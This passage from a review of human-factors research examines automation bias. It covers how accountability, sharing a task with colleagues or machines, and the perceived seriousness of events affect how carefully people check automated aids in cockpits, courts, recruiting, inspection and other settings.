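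Wilkins found a clearer case of accountability redirecting effort. Forty students each ran a simulated hospital alongside a computer agent that ran a second one. Half read beforehand that an expert would interview them and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a hard drive had failed and nothing was being recorded. Students who expected the interview lent staff to the agent more often (13.9 times on average, against 9.25). As a result, the agent's hospital treated more patients and their own treated fewer, but the combined total hardly changed (137.6 against 135.8, a difference well within chance). These students felt no better prepared to justify their decisions than the others did. The study did not test automation bias, because the agent gave no advice that could be wrong.

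### Pilots who felt accountable

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers went back over the data, though, they found that pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability for their performance and for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

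The correlation does not show that felt responsibility reduces automation bias, though it may, and the experimenters may simply have failed to produce that feeling. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions pilots received, but not how accountable they felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might do nothing. Pilots' performance may also affect how responsible they feel. A pilot who has just caught several faults has good grounds for reporting that he took responsibility for his use of the automation, while one who has missed them may prefer to think that the matter was outside his control. The pattern is also more likely to be a coincidence because the researchers found it after the planned comparison had failed.

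The lack of an effect is also hard to interpret. Airline pilots hold licences, carry passengers and take regular tests, so an experimenter's instruction may add very little to the accountability they already feel. If so, we can infer almost nothing from the experiment about how the instruction would affect people who don't already feel accountable. Simulator studies with professional crews also tend to be small, so they could easily miss a moderate effect.

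An earlier summary by the same group, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), reports that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable verified more and made fewer errors. It probably describes early results from the same research programme, so it should not count as independent confirmation. But it does specify that these participants felt accountable for their strategies for interacting with the automation. That is closer to process than to outcome accountability and fits Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions fairly well, although the finding is only a correlation.

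### Recruiters and combat identification

Later experiments have not settled the matter. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Accountability would ideally have this effect, because checking advice is more useful when the advice is more likely to be wrong. However, each combination of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so a few unusual students could produce or hide such a pattern.

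Kupfer and colleagues used a task closer to an ordinary job. Their 93 participants, most of them psychology students, played recruiters who had to choose five out of ten applicants, first for a marketing post and then for a post running a psychosocial facility. A supposedly AI-driven dashboard rated the applicants. For each post, it overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening more detailed pages.

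One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the dashboard's assessments. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. In the first task, participants opened an average of 8.3 of the most detailed applicant pages after the basic instructions, 15.2 after the warning about errors and 10.5 after the message about responsibility. Only the warning made a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose applicants, but every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room to improve.

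Kupfer and colleagues concluded that telling people they were responsible did not increase verification. This fairly summarizes the significance tests, but the estimates are much less definite. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the responsibility message ran from about 4 fewer page views to 8 more. The warning about errors added about 7, so the data don't rule out that the responsibility message worked as well as the warning.

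The check on whether the message made people feel responsible is also doubtful. Participants rated how much they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. The group that had read about the law agreed more (3.5 out of 5, against 2.6 for the basic group). But the basic instructions never mentioned the law, so someone in that group could have felt entirely responsible for the choice and still disagreed.

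The message about responsibility also combined a legal duty, an assertion of responsibility and an expected interview, so even a clear effect would not have shown which of them mattered. Unlike the warning, it gave people no reason to think the dashboard was wrong, only a reason to care if it was. People who already believe an aid is accurate may care about the result and still see no reason to check the aid.

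### When disagreement needs the explanation

In many jobs, accountable people mainly have to explain why they departed from the machine, rather than why they made an error. For example, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial may have a computer-generated risk score in the file. She will be asked why she ignored a high score if she releases the defendant and he commits a violent crime, but nobody will know if she detains someone who would have done no harm. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites experiments with risk assessments as evidence that algorithmic outputs can change how people weigh responsibility, as well as how they weigh evidence.

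An invented example shows how strong this pressure could be. The judge thinks there is only a 10% chance that a high score is right about this defendant. Her penalty is 50 in blame if she releases someone who goes on to offend, 5 in blame if she detains someone harmless, and 2 in effort if she has to write down reasons for departing from the score. Her expected penalty is 0.10 × 50 + 2 = 7 for release and 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 for detention, so she detains him, even though she thinks there is a 90% chance he is harmless. She would release him only if she thought the chance that the score was right was below about 5%. That threshold would be 50% if both mistakes brought equal blame and she did not have to write reasons. A violent crime may well be worse than a needless detention, but nothing ensures that the difference in blame matches the difference in harm.

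A low score has the opposite effect, because it gives her some protection if she releases a defendant who then offends. She is therefore drawn towards whatever the score recommends, whether that is detention or release.

A doctor whose prescriptions pass through a monitoring system faces a related problem, even if the system gives no advice about individual patients. If an unusual opioid prescription triggers a flag and a demand for an explanation, but refusing to prescribe triggers nothing even when it leaves a patient in untreated pain, the doctor will soon learn that refusing is less trouble.

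Even a little extra work can discourage people from disagreeing with an AI suggestion. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, as writing a justification does.

Aghazadeh and colleagues tested the effect of mild pressure to justify oneself. Their 410 online participants estimated the value of a house, received advice that was always 6% below their estimate, and then gave a final figure. Half were deciding whether to sell the house. The other half were reporting its value on a business loan application, where they could expect a loan officer to examine it. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.72 in the loan condition and 0.53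 in the selling condition. They gave a human estate agent's advice an average weight of only 0.58 in the loan condition.

Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted the difference between 0.72 and 0.53, and it has other possible explanations. The advice was always lower than the participants' own estimates, and someone filling in a loan application might prefer a cautious figure regardless of the algorithm. The pressure was also slight, with participants' concern about justifying their use of the advice averaging 3.8 out of 7 in the loan condition and 3.4 in the selling condition. The researchers measured reliance, not error, so participants who gave the algorithm more weight may have made better estimates. When participants learned that the algorithm was accurate 90% of the time, the gap between the conditions shrank to 0.70 against 0.65.

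In a smaller follow-up that reveals more about motives, 101 people had to value a house for a loan application and could choose either a human or an algorithm as their adviser. Of those told to give an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to give an accurate one. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although a measure that included the strength of people's preferences reached it on a one-tailed test. Participants on the whole thought the human was more prone to bias and the algorithm slightly more prone to error. Some people may therefore prefer a machine because its advice looks impartial, even if they would trust a person more to get the answer right.

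However, accountability does not always lead people to favour the machine. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that studies of financial reporting generally find that people discount an algorithm's advice relative to a human's, especially when the risk of inspection is high. An auditor who expects an inspector to ask how the software reached its figure may find a human specialist's advice easier to defend. How people respond to pressure to justify themselves presumably depends on who will ask and what answers that person will accept.

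### Whether defensive deference is bias

Suppose the judge reads the whole file, concludes that the score is wrong, and follows it anyway to protect herself. This is not automation bias in the sense of using an aid's output in place of seeking and weighing evidence, because she has sought and weighed the evidence herself. It is still over-reliance, because she gives the score more influence over her decision than its accuracy warrants. It may also be morally worse than an honest mistake, since she knowingly leaves the defendant to bear the consequences.

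Jovchevski and colleagues' concept of strong automation bias is harder to apply to the judge. It covers people who, like her, follow an aid despite attending to evidence against it. But Jovchevski and colleagues explain strong bias by excessive trust, and she does not trust the score at all. They also object morally that such deference compromises a duty to exercise human judgment. That objection still seems to apply to her, because she formed a judgment and then declined to act on it.

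Researchers explain over-reliance in different ways. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* says it typically arises without any intention to offload responsibility. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, says it may also come from a desire to avoid responsibility for a decision. Both explanations can be right about different people, but a record of decisions shows only that the judge agreed with the score, not why.

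To tell defensive deference from automation bias, researchers could ask judges to estimate the risk privately before and after they see the score. If a judge's estimate stays the same and only her decision changes, she is probably protecting herself. If her estimate moves towards a score that the file contradicts, that looks more like bias. Researchers could also remove the requirement to give reasons in randomly chosen cases. This should change the decisions of judges who defer defensively and have much less effect on those who trust the score.

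In practice, following the score as a sensible precaution against blame may turn into weak automation bias. A check is worth making only if it could change what the operator does. Once the judge knows that she will follow the score whatever the file contains, reading the file closely is wasted effort, and sooner or later she will probably skim it. At that point the score really has replaced the evidence. A new colleague who learns the job from her may follow the score without ever having doubted it.

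The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A warning that the score is sometimes wrong, like the one Kupfer and colleagues gave their recruiters, does not help a judge who already thinks it is wrong. She needs to know that she can be questioned for agreeing with the score as well as for disagreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the review of both agreements and disagreements in accountable oversight. Since most decisions will agree with a good system, a court could review a random sample of the agreements. The reviewer would have to ask what else in the file supported the decision, because otherwise the judge could always answer that the score was high.

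## Responsibility shared with colleagues and machines

Many people who use automated aids share the job with someone else. An airliner has two pilots, and two radiologists often read the same breast X-rays. Employers add the second person in the hope that each will catch what the other misses, but either may do less because the other is there. The same could be true of someone who works only with a machine.

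Diffusion of responsibility is a weaker feeling of responsibility among people who share a task. *Check the box!* describes it as unconscious delegation to co-workers, and says it also occurs when people share tasks with automated systems. Social loafing is a drop in effort when people work on a pooled task rather than alone. In the classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when they were in a group. How carefully a person checks can differ from how responsible they feel, so evidence about one effect does not show whether the other occurred.

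### From loafing in groups to loafing beside a machine

People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their own work duplicates the partner's. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) argue in *Lean back or lean in?* that the same could happen when people work with machines. A reliable aid is a competent partner, and an operator who checks it repeats work it has already done. The argument also assumes that people see the machine as a member of the team. To support this, Cymek and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Nass, Fogg and Moon, which found that people readily perceive computers as team partners, and later work in which people were polite to machines.

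Operators may check a reliable aid less even if they don't think of it as a colleague, because each check is less valuable. To show that social loafing is involved, an experiment has to keep the aid's accuracy constant and vary something social, such as whether anyone will see what each party contributed. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think them through. This is close to a description of automation bias, so the term alone does not identify a separate cause.

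Some correlational evidence suggests that people hand responsibility to an aid. In the 1999 flight-task experiment, Skitka asked the aided students afterwards whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Agreement correlated with both omission errors (0.44) and commission errors (0.66). But the belief that the aid made their responses more accurate, which looks more like ordinary trust, correlated almost as strongly (0.44 and 0.59). Students who had followed the aid throughout may also have agreed simply because that was what they had done.

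### Two-person crews

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt published an experiment in 2000 on whether a second person reduces these errors. Skitka's NASA report appears to describe the same study. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on much the same flight task, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The pilot in each pair did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for other cockpit duties.

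Adding a second person made no significant difference to the number of errors. Across all conditions, crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. If one person misses 31% of unannounced events, two people who miss them independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. The pairs evidently missed far more. They may have loafed, the co-pilots may have been distracted, or the pilots may have ignored what their co-pilots told them. The experimenters recorded errors but not where people looked, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

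The experiment also tested three kinds of training. Some crews were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must verify and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. Neither the order to verify nor the prompt had a significant effect by itself. The result for the prompt is not very surprising, since a word that accompanies every instruction does not show which ones are wrong, and it cannot appear when the aid misses an event. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59, against 3.84 with the standard training, but did not significantly reduce omission errors.

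Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues reported a similar study of 48 airline pilots in 2001. Automation bias persisted in professional two-person crews. The importance of the event made a difference, but training and prompts to verify did not. Skitka's report mentions a companion simulation, apparently this one, in which no pilots flew alone, so any comparison with solo pilots has to rely on other experiments. The study is good evidence that crews still make these errors, but weaker evidence that the second pilot prevents none of them.

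### Partners who check less

In Berlin, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) logged what each person checked. People cross-checked automation less, and had a higher risk of omission errors, when they believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. But people working alone already checked almost everything, so pairs had little room to do better, and neither study compared a pair's combined checking with one person's.

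In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 participants three simultaneous tasks in a simulated chemical plant. One task was to verify an automated system's diagnoses by opening two readings for each. The system made 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes, all of them correct. Half of the participants believed they shared this task with the person at the next workstation and that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's performance. They fully checked an average of 84.56 diagnoses, compared with 112.28 for people working alone. Pairs checked 125 between them, counting a diagnosis if either partner had checked it, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

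Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person, but their figures suggest that some of the benefit remained. Two people who each checked as much as a solo participant, and chose independently what to check, would cover about 137 of the 144 diagnoses. The pairs achieved roughly half of that possible gain over working alone, and in a study this small, a non-significant difference does not show that the gain was zero. More worrying, the pairs' clear early advantage nearly vanished later as people working alone began to check more.

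Participants' feelings did not closely match their checking. People with a partner were much less inclined to say they were solely responsible for monitoring, which was accurate. Yet they did not report significantly less motivation or feel significantly less liable for the result.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek added a group of pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance after the session. Members of pairs who expected only a team evaluation again cross-checked less than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer automation failures. Even their combined performance was no better than one person's. Members of the pairs who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, so together they did have an advantage over one person. This is the best evidence that loafing was the cause, because both groups had a partner and the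 same automation but differed in whether they expected anyone to look at their own performance.

### A robot that goes first

Cymek and colleagues then replaced the human partner with an industrial robot arm. They analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and the students used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. One group believed that the robot had already inspected their boards, and saw its marks around the defects. The others searched unmarked boards while the robot supposedly inspected a different set. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80.

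Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2. The difference was significant on an apparently one-sided test but would probably have narrowly missed significance on a two-sided one. The groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they uncovered, how long they searched or how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept up the search routine but paid less attention, as some participants seem to have done in Manzey's life-support simulation. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure attention directly.

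Another explanation, unrelated to teamwork, is what Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calls the low-prevalence effect. In visual search, people who rarely find a target become more likely to miss one. Students working alone had 72 defects to find in the first 240 images, but the robot had already marked all of these for the students who worked after it. Those students might have become worse at searching even if they had thought the marks came from an ordinary program. Testing another group who saw the same marks described that way would help to separate the two explanations.

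An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis gives less support to the idea that people loaf when they work with robots. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone, with another person or with a robot. Output did not differ between working alone and working in a team, though participants tended to report the least effort when they worked with the robot.

### Felt responsibility and causal share

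People who work with a very good aid may feel less responsible because they really do contribute less. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, developed a way to measure that contribution. It is the proportion of the uncertainty about a person's decisions that remains once one knows what the aid indicated:

causal share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

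Here X is the person's decision, Y is the aid's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose an aid flags half of all items as defective and an inspector rejects half of them, so H(X) is 1 bit. If the inspector agrees with the aid 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the inspector's causal share is 47%. With 98% agreement the share is 14%, and with complete agreement it is zero.

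In the first experiment, 60 students sorted rectangles into "intact" and "defective" by height, with help from aids of different accuracy. The heights of the two groups overlapped, so nobody could be certain. Students who found the heights hard to tell apart should have left most decisions to the accurate aid, which would have given them 12% of the responsibility. Their actual share was 46%, and they would have done better to follow the aid every time. They relied on it too little, which is the reverse of automation bias.

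Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the task with 30 pairs of students. In each pair, one student did the task while the other watched. Workers and observers judged the aids and the human's share of responsibility similarly overall, but observers took too little account of the aid's capabilities when judging the worker's contribution. A manager who makes the same mistake may blame an operator for an accident that happened because the operator rightly trusted the system.

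Causal share does not measure how carefully someone checks. An inspector who examines every item and finds that an excellent aid is always right has a share of zero, and so does one who accepts its answers without looking. An inspector who ignores the aid and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. A low share could therefore mean either that someone is neglecting the evidence or that the evidence consistently supports the aid's answers.

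In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants with only one available action, and so almost no influence, felt less responsible for the final crash. They also rated their causal role and their understanding of the situation lower. They rejected the AI's remaining action in only 22 of about 700 decisions. They decided faster than the other groups, perhaps because they thought less about each situation or because they had fewer actions to compare. They rated their responsibility only after the crash, so the ratings do not show that feeling less responsible had made them less careful beforehand.

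Sharing a decision with a machine may not feel very different from sharing it with a person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, used a version of the dictator game, in which players divide money with someone who has no say. Participants decided jointly with either another person or a machine, and the type of partner had no detectable effect on perceived responsibility or guilt. Machines may therefore reduce people's sense of responsibility about as much as human partners do, or neither may reduce it much.

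Outside observers also seem to treat AI and human advisers similarly. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports experiments with biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, and they reduced the blame about as much when a person had given advice. This is compatible with Douer and Meyer's result, since observers may reduce the blame to account for the machine's role but still not reduce it enough.

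### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer's usefulness seems to depend heavily on what that reviewer can see. Cymek describes two experiments she and Manzey published in 2022, in which people checked the quality of chemicals one after the other while doing other tasks. When the second person could see the results of a highly reliable first person, they checked much less and missed more defects. Neither person loafed when the results were hidden. Pairs found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

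Cymek then tried a single task without competing work. Sixty people searched 320 simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E, alone or as the first or second reader in a pair. Second readers could not see the first reader's marks. No group showed social loafing. In another experiment with 57 people, second readers saw marks from a scripted, very reliable partner. These second readers spent less time per image than first readers (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6). For the last quarter of the images, the scripted partner marked nothing.

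The table compares these pairs with those in the 2016 chemical-plant study. The middle column shows the result calculated for two people if each worked as well as someone alone and their misses were independent.

| Task | One person | Two independent people | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated diagnoses checked | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| Letters found, first reader's marks hidden | 40% | 64% | 71% |
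| Letters found in the last quarter, after earlier marks | 36% | 59% | 67% |

The last row makes showing marks look better than it is. Cymek combined the finds of real first readers with those of second readers who had never seen their marks, so both had searched these images without the other's answers. Along with the improvement, pairs in the first letter experiment raised 3.0 false alarms over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone, and spent about twice as long on each image. No solo reader had twice the time, so the experiment does not show that adding a second person is better than having one person work more slowly.

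None of the letter searches involved an automated aid. With an aid, two reviewers who see the same wrong advice may both accept it, however hard they work. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of an aid's errors. A second, fully independent reviewer would raise this to 91%. But if 20% of the errors are so plausible that every reviewer accepts them, the second reviewer would raise it only to about 79%, even with no loafing.

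A second reviewer is therefore most likely to help if they examine the original evidence without seeing the aid's output or the first reviewer's answer. Each reviewer should record an answer separately, which also makes individual feedback possible. Such feedback restored the advantage of pairs in Cymek's 2018 experiment. The letter experiments counted a target as found if either reader marked it, but a hospital cannot act on every mark, so someone has to investigate disagreements. The junior reviewer's independent answer makes no difference to the patient if the senior reviewer's answer is always accepted, and interviews that Cymek cites suggest that staff who double-check medication doses tend to defer to authority.

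## Perceived criticality of events

Perceived criticality is how serious an operator believes the consequences of missing or mishandling an event would be. For a pilot, a wrong altitude can kill everyone on board, while a wrong radio frequency often means only an unanswered call. Perceived criticality should affect how much operators check, because checking is more valuable when the mistake it could prevent is more serious.

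Since perceived criticality is a belief, it can differ from actual severity. A new pharmacist who has never heard of a dangerous drug interaction may treat a warning about it as trivial. Perceived criticality also differs from the operator's own risk of harm. A pilot's mistake can injure the pilot as well as the passengers, while a radiologist's mistake harms only the patient, yet both may think a miss would be equally terrible. Paying people for accuracy gives them a financial reason to avoid mistakes but does not make the event more serious.

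An event's likelihood matters separately from its severity. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that would cost 10,000 is an expected loss of 1, while a 1 in 20 chance of a failure that would cost 50 is an expected loss of 2.5. The minor failure may therefore deserve more checking.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) uses "severity" differently, to mean how extreme a case is. A university applicant with exceptionally good or bad grades is an extreme case, for example. The survey reports that people often ignore the AI in extreme cases, where the answer looks obvious, and rely on it more in moderate ones. This complicates research on criticality, because serious cases are often easy to judge. A large tumour is usually more dangerous than a small one and also easier to see, so a radiologist who misses fewer large tumours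 has not necessarily looked harder for them.

### Which failures pilots missed

In the 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, the automation mishandled an altitude, a heading and a radio frequency without alerting the pilots. Omission errors varied with how serious it would be to miss each event. Pilots were more likely to catch the altitude and heading problems than the wrong frequency. In the 2001 study of two-person crews, the importance of an event again helped predict how well pilots did.

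This is consistent with pilots checking more when more is at stake, but the events also differed in other ways. Pilots learn to scan altitude and heading constantly, and the cockpit displays both prominently. They may keep scanning out of habit, without thinking about the consequences on a particular flight. Pilots also tend to discover a wrong frequency at the next radio call, when nobody answers, so leaving it until then may reflect a good judgment of how much attention it deserves.

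A better test would keep the event the same and change only its consequences. Researchers could tell some pilots that an altitude change will keep them clear of another aircraft, and tell others that the airspace is empty. They could then ask the pilots how serious a mistake would be and record how often each pilot looked at the altimeter. If the first group looked more often, scanning habits and display design could not explain the difference.

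### The false engine fire

The gravest event in the 1998 study was the false engine-fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today, and Parasuraman and Manzey report in their 2010 review that all of them did. This doesn't fit the idea that criticality simply makes pilots more careful, since they should then have checked this warning most thoroughly.

One explanation is that criticality protects against missed events but encourages people to obey alarms. An operator who dreads missing a fire has a reason to look for signs of one, and also a reason to act on weak evidence. Acting makes sense when

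chance the fire is real × loss from ignoring it > chance it is false × loss from a needless shutdown

If ignoring a real fire would be 20 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, the pilot should shut the engine down when the chance of a real fire is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. On this account, the fear that leads pilots to notice a silent failure also leads them to follow a false warning.

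However, this reasoning justifies acting on an unconfirmed warning only if the pilot cannot check it first. A look at the other fire indicators would have taken little time, though the pilots may have felt they had no time even for that. The pilots afterwards thought it was safer to leave the engine running if a warning was unconfirmed, so at least in hindsight they did not regard a shutdown as the cautious choice.

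Of the pilots who shut the engine down, 67% recalled at least one sign of fire besides the warning, although the simulator had shown none. Crews in the 2001 study had false memories of the same kind. The pilots who recalled extra signs may have seen no conflict between what they did and the rule they endorsed, because they believed that something besides the warning had confirmed the fire.

It is unclear when that belief arose. The warning may have led pilots to see a normal reading as abnormal, or they may have filled in the memory later, reasoning that they would not have shut down an engine without confirmation. A few participants in Manzey's life-support simulation made similar memory errors, but they answered immediately. The pilots answered after the trial, so their memories had more time to change. If the error began in perception, a greater sense of danger might not have helped, because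 a pilot who expects a fire may see signs of one even when checking carefully.

There is only weak evidence that pilots are more likely to obey automation when an event is critical. The study had few pilots, and it included only one commission event, so its false fire warning cannot be compared with a false warning about something minor. A fire warning is more serious than a wrong frequency, but it also draws more attention, and pilots rehearse their response to it until it is almost automatic. Any of these differences could have caused the shutdowns.

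High criticality is not necessary for commission errors. The students in Skitka's 1999 experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, though they risked nothing worse than a mistake in a laboratory exercise. High criticality might still make these errors more common, but the pilots' higher error rate does not establish this, because the pilots and students differed in training, equipment and task.

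Jovchevski and colleagues describe how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators had acted on the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Failing to stop a real missile could also have cost lives, and the fear of that may have outweighed their doubts. But air defence crews must decide very quickly, so it is unclear whether the operators relied on the system because of the seriousness of the threat, the shortage of time, or both.

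### When the computer and the gauges disagree

Skitka also tested whether people make commission errors because they prefer doing something to doing nothing. In most of her group's experiments, the aid's false instructions had called for action when the gauges implied that none was needed, so following the aid and wanting to act led to the same response.

Her final report to NASA describes three written scenarios that address this problem. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. Students read how reliable each source was and chose which to follow. They did this repeatedly, with different levels of reliability and risk. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, so an average near zero meant no general preference for either.

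In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicated a fire in one engine and recommended turning it off, while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. The risk depended on whether the nearest airport was near or far. Risk had no significant effect, and students generally followed whichever source was more reliable.

This result does not show that people ignore criticality. A distant airport makes it worse to turn off the wrong engine, but equally so for either engine, so the best choice between them stays the same. Greater danger should make a pilot check more, but the students already had all the information, so this effect could not appear in the scenario.

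Skitka modelled the scenario on the 1992 checklist study by Mosier and colleagues, in which pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine three times as often as those with a traditional one. Both groups faced the same danger, so something about the automated checklist made the difference. A general urge to act would not explain it either because, as Skitka describes it, the pilots had to decide which of two engines was more damaged.

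The second scenario gave 69 students a choice between stopping a car with possible engine trouble and driving home. For half of them, the computer indicated trouble while the gauges showed normal readings, and for the other half the reverse was true. In a safe neighbourhood, students tended to stop whichever source indicated a problem, even if it was the less reliable one. In an unsafe neighbourhood, this preference disappeared. Stopping was more dangerous there, but the possible damage to the engine was the same.

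The third scenario comes closer to testing criticality. Sixty-one students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. Shutting it down would cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. In some choices, leaving an overheating reactor running could also release radioactivity and harm people nearby, while in others there was no health hazard.

Students followed the computer's call for a shutdown in about 68% of choices and the gauges' call in about 69% (converted from average scores of 0.36 and −0.38). They favoured whichever source raised the alarm, and did so much more when people's health was at risk. This is fairly direct evidence that more serious consequences make people more willing to act on an alarm, but it doesn't suggest that they make people more willing to trust a computer.

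Following a less reliable source can be rational when ignoring it could have worse consequences, although Skitka treats this choice as a departure from rationality. Suppose one source warns that a reactor is overheating and is right 80% of the time, while another reports no problem and is right 90% of the time, and they make their errors independently. If overheating and normal operation were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still about 31%. Shutting it down is then the better choice if a missed fault would be more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown, and a release of radioactivity could easily be that bad.

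The answer depends heavily on how common the fault is. If only 1 in 100 such situations involved real overheating, the chance would fall to about 0.4%, and a missed fault would have to be more than 220 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown to justify shutting down. The students had no information about how common the fault was, so we cannot tell from their choices whether they were too ready to shut the reactor down.

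The scenarios also poorly represent automation bias in practice, because the students saw the contradicting evidence without having to look for it and nobody was harmed if they chose badly. Skitka found no overall preference for the computer in any of the three scenarios, which she took as evidence that people in the flight task had failed to check the gauges rather than simply discounted them. A real operator has to decide whether to look for such evidence before deciding which source to believe, and criticality may affect those decisions differently.

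### Raising the stakes in experiments

To study whether people choose to check automation, researchers need participants who have something to lose. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, a review, argues that people need trust only when they face a risk or think they do. In the limited research available, whether people acted as if they trusted the automation depended on both the presence of risk and how risky they thought the situation was.

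The review distinguishes this situational risk from relational risk, the danger of depending on a particular partner. People who perceive more relational risk trust the automation much less. The distinction helps explain why "risk" can seem to have contradictory effects. A storm makes a flight more dangerous without making the autopilot seem worse, and a pilot overwhelmed by the storm may even rely more on the autopilot. But a pilot who thinks the autopilot itself is dangerous has a reason to switch it off.

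*Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* (Hoesterey and Onnasch, 2021) develops a way to make participants feel at risk without endangering them. Participants worked at different heights in virtual reality and could experience a virtual fall if they made a mistake. The first study found medium to large effects on participants' feeling of risk but did not test automation bias.

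The two researchers then used the method to study how people check automation. Participants diagnosed faults using automation that either supplied information or recommended a decision. Those who received recommendations checked the automation less than those who received information, and their checking declined as the automation remained reliable. This decline was much smaller when they worked at a dangerous height, although the height did not affect how much they said they trusted the automation. The result suggests that ordinary laboratory studies may underestimate how much people check when a mistake would hurt them.

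The virtual task is good evidence that danger can keep people checking automation, but the danger was to the participants themselves. A radiologist or judge doesn't risk anything like a fall, even if a mistake would have serious consequences for someone else. Participants could also fall whether they wrongly accepted the automation's answer or wrongly rejected it. With a fire alarm in a cockpit, ignoring a real warning seems much worse than obeying a false one. Danger might therefore encourage people to check the automation in the virtual task but obey it hastily in the cockpit.

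In *Raising the Stakes*, Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith (2024) asked online workers to identify fake reviews with advice from an AI system. They created performance pressure by using people's dislike of losing money they might have earned. Workers under greater pressure used the advice more appropriately, and in particular were better at rejecting it when it was wrong. This held whether or not the AI explained its advice.

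That is the opposite of what the engine-fire case would suggest, but the two results are compatible. Calling an honest review fake and calling a fake review honest both counted as wrong answers, so higher stakes gave workers a reason to be accurate but no reason to prefer one mistake over the other. The stakes were also a matter of payment, so workers did not have to believe that a fake review was serious. Payment does not reliably prevent over-reliance. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants played for money, and many still followed AI-labelled advice against their own reading of the evidence.

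Research on preferences suggests that people are more cautious when the stakes are high. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, cite research in which people preferred to evaluate an AI's output themselves when the risk was high, and other research in which they were slower to accept advice when accuracy mattered. But the pilots with the false fire warning also said, on a questionnaire, that they preferred to have confirmation. A stated preference for checking is weak evidence that someone will check during an actual alarm.

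### Online workers and experts

If higher stakes reduce automation bias, study participants paid a small fee might show more of it than professionals doing their own work. Ziadeh and Knoche looked for this pattern in research on AI systems that explain their recommendations. They report that nine studies found automation bias and four did not.

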